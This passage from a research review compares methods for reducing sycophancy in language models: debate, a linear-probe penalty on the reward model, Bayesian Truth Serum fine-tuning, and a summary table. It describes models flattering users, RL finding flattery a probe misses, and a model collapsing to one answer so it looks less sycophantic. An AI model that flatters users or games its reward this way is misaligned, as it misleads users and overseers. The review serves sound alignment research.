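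Most of these studies used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters supported their claims mainly with quotations that the system had verified. Wen and colleagues' reading model could invent quotations, with no opponent or automatic check to expose them. Debate may therefore work well when the judge lacks information that a quotation can supply. It is less clear that debate helps when the judge has all the information but can't follow the argument, as would often happen with an advanced proof or a large program.

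### Removing flattery from the reward

A developer can also keep the ordinary preference reward and try to correct its known bias toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues derived how large a penalty on agreement should be but did not show how to detect it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a detector from the reward model's internal activity.

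They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell sycophantic answers from others by the activations inside the reward model as it reads them. The probe's output is a sycophancy score S, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for the rest. The corrected reward is

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

The researchers chose λ so that, across answers to the same request, the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward, so the original reward still had more influence.

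To test the correction, the researchers asked a model for feedback on 300 poems. For each poem, the user gave no opinion, said they really liked it, or said they really disliked it. The model wrote up to 32 answers, and the reward model picked the best. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback was more positive than when the user had given no opinion. Sycophancy is how much more often this happened when the user said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy with the ordinary reward and reduced it with the corrected one.

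Selecting from 32 answers is a mild test of the probe, because reinforcement learning would give the assistant many more chances to find flattery that the probe doesn't detect. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle. In their example of the probe at work, a model was asked whether it is better to stick to one's values or adapt to others. It recommended authenticity, and the probe gave words such as "integrity" the least sycophantic scores. This is less reassuring than they take it to be, because an answer can praise integrity and still tell a user exactly what they want to hear.

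The poem test also doesn't measure whether the feedback was good. A model that praised every poem highly, whatever the user thought of it, would show no sycophancy by this measure. Papadatos and Freedman leave the effect on the overall quality of answers to future work.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) makes the most unusual proposal, which uses neither labels nor raters. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

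To see why this favours honesty, suppose that respondents who believe A expect 70% of people to answer A, while those who believe B expect 50%. This difference is reasonable because having an opinion is evidence that others share it. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). A respondent who believes A expects the actual share for A to be 70% but the average prediction to be only about 63%, because those who believe B predict a lower share. Answering A should therefore earn ln(0.70/0.63), or about 0.10. The same respondent expects 30% of people to answer B and the average prediction to be about 35%, so answering B should earn about −0.15, which makes A the better answer to give.

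In the experiment, a small model, SmolLM3, answered each true-or-false question 64 times, with a prediction each time, and these answers served as the respondents. Every training question included a user's opinion. A second part of the reward scored the predictions for accuracy, which matters because if they underestimate how many answers will follow the user, agreeing with the user looks surprisingly common and earns a reward.

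After training, a user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of 100 test questions, down from 23%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points. Training the same model on correct answers gave a similar result, with the opinion changing 5% of answers, so the method provided most of the benefit of an answer key.

However, an older, simpler method did slightly better. Fine-tuning the model on artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion cut the rate to 1%. This used about one eightieth as much computing, because the model didn't have to write 64 answers to every question. But it requires correct answers to train on, so the Truth Serum makes sense only where those are scarce.

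The method also worked less well on other models. On the same test, three of the five models hardly changed. For a fourth, Phi-3, the researchers had to choose by hand which version to keep, using the correct answers that the method was supposed to do without. In a test with repeated pushback, all five held their position longer, by 0.2 to 1.0 turns out of five, though the gain was not statistically significant for two of them. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

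When the researchers removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to almost everything. It then appeared much less sycophantic under the prompt used in training, because it gave that answer whatever the user wanted. The failure was visible only in its accuracy, which had fallen to about 50%. Rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full method, although that reward doesn't depend on the model's own answer. The researchers can't explain this, so the theory may not be the main explanation for why the method works.

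Even if the theory is right, it shows only that the model will report what it believes. A model that wrongly believes muscle turns into fat would learn to say so more consistently. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the reward can't distinguish a group of answers that are all truthful from a group that all state the opposite, so they rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

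### The objectives side by side

The gains below come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Objective | Judge | Measured gain | Cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A model that grades against principles or a rubric | Sycophancy in difficult relationship conversations about halved between two Claude models, cause uncertain | Not isolated from other changes | Errors in the rules and faults the grader misses |
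| Later outcomes | A simulated user who has learned the outcome | Regret rate of 23%, against 64% with immediate feedback | Simulated satisfaction down from about 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 | Better options the user never hears about |
| Confessions | A reward model that scores only the honesty of the report | Nearly 100% of failures admitted in one test, and unadmitted failures in 4.4% of all stress-test cases | A second output to write and grade | Mistakes the model doesn't recognise and questions nobody asks |
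| Prover-verifier games | A smaller model, with an answer key | People judge the helpful solutions more accurately | Part of the accuracy that correctness training would give | Tasks without known answers |
| Debate | A person or model that hears both sides | Better than a single adviser in one study, no improvement in another | Two arguments to produce and weigh | Arguments the judge can't follow |
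| Probe penalty | A classifier inside the reward model | Stronger selection reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it | Effect on answer quality not tested | Flattery the probe misses and praise given to everyone |
| Truth Serum | The model's other answers to the same question | Answers changed by a user's opinion down from 23% to 4% | About 80 times the computing of fine-tuning on labelled examples | False beliefs the model already has |
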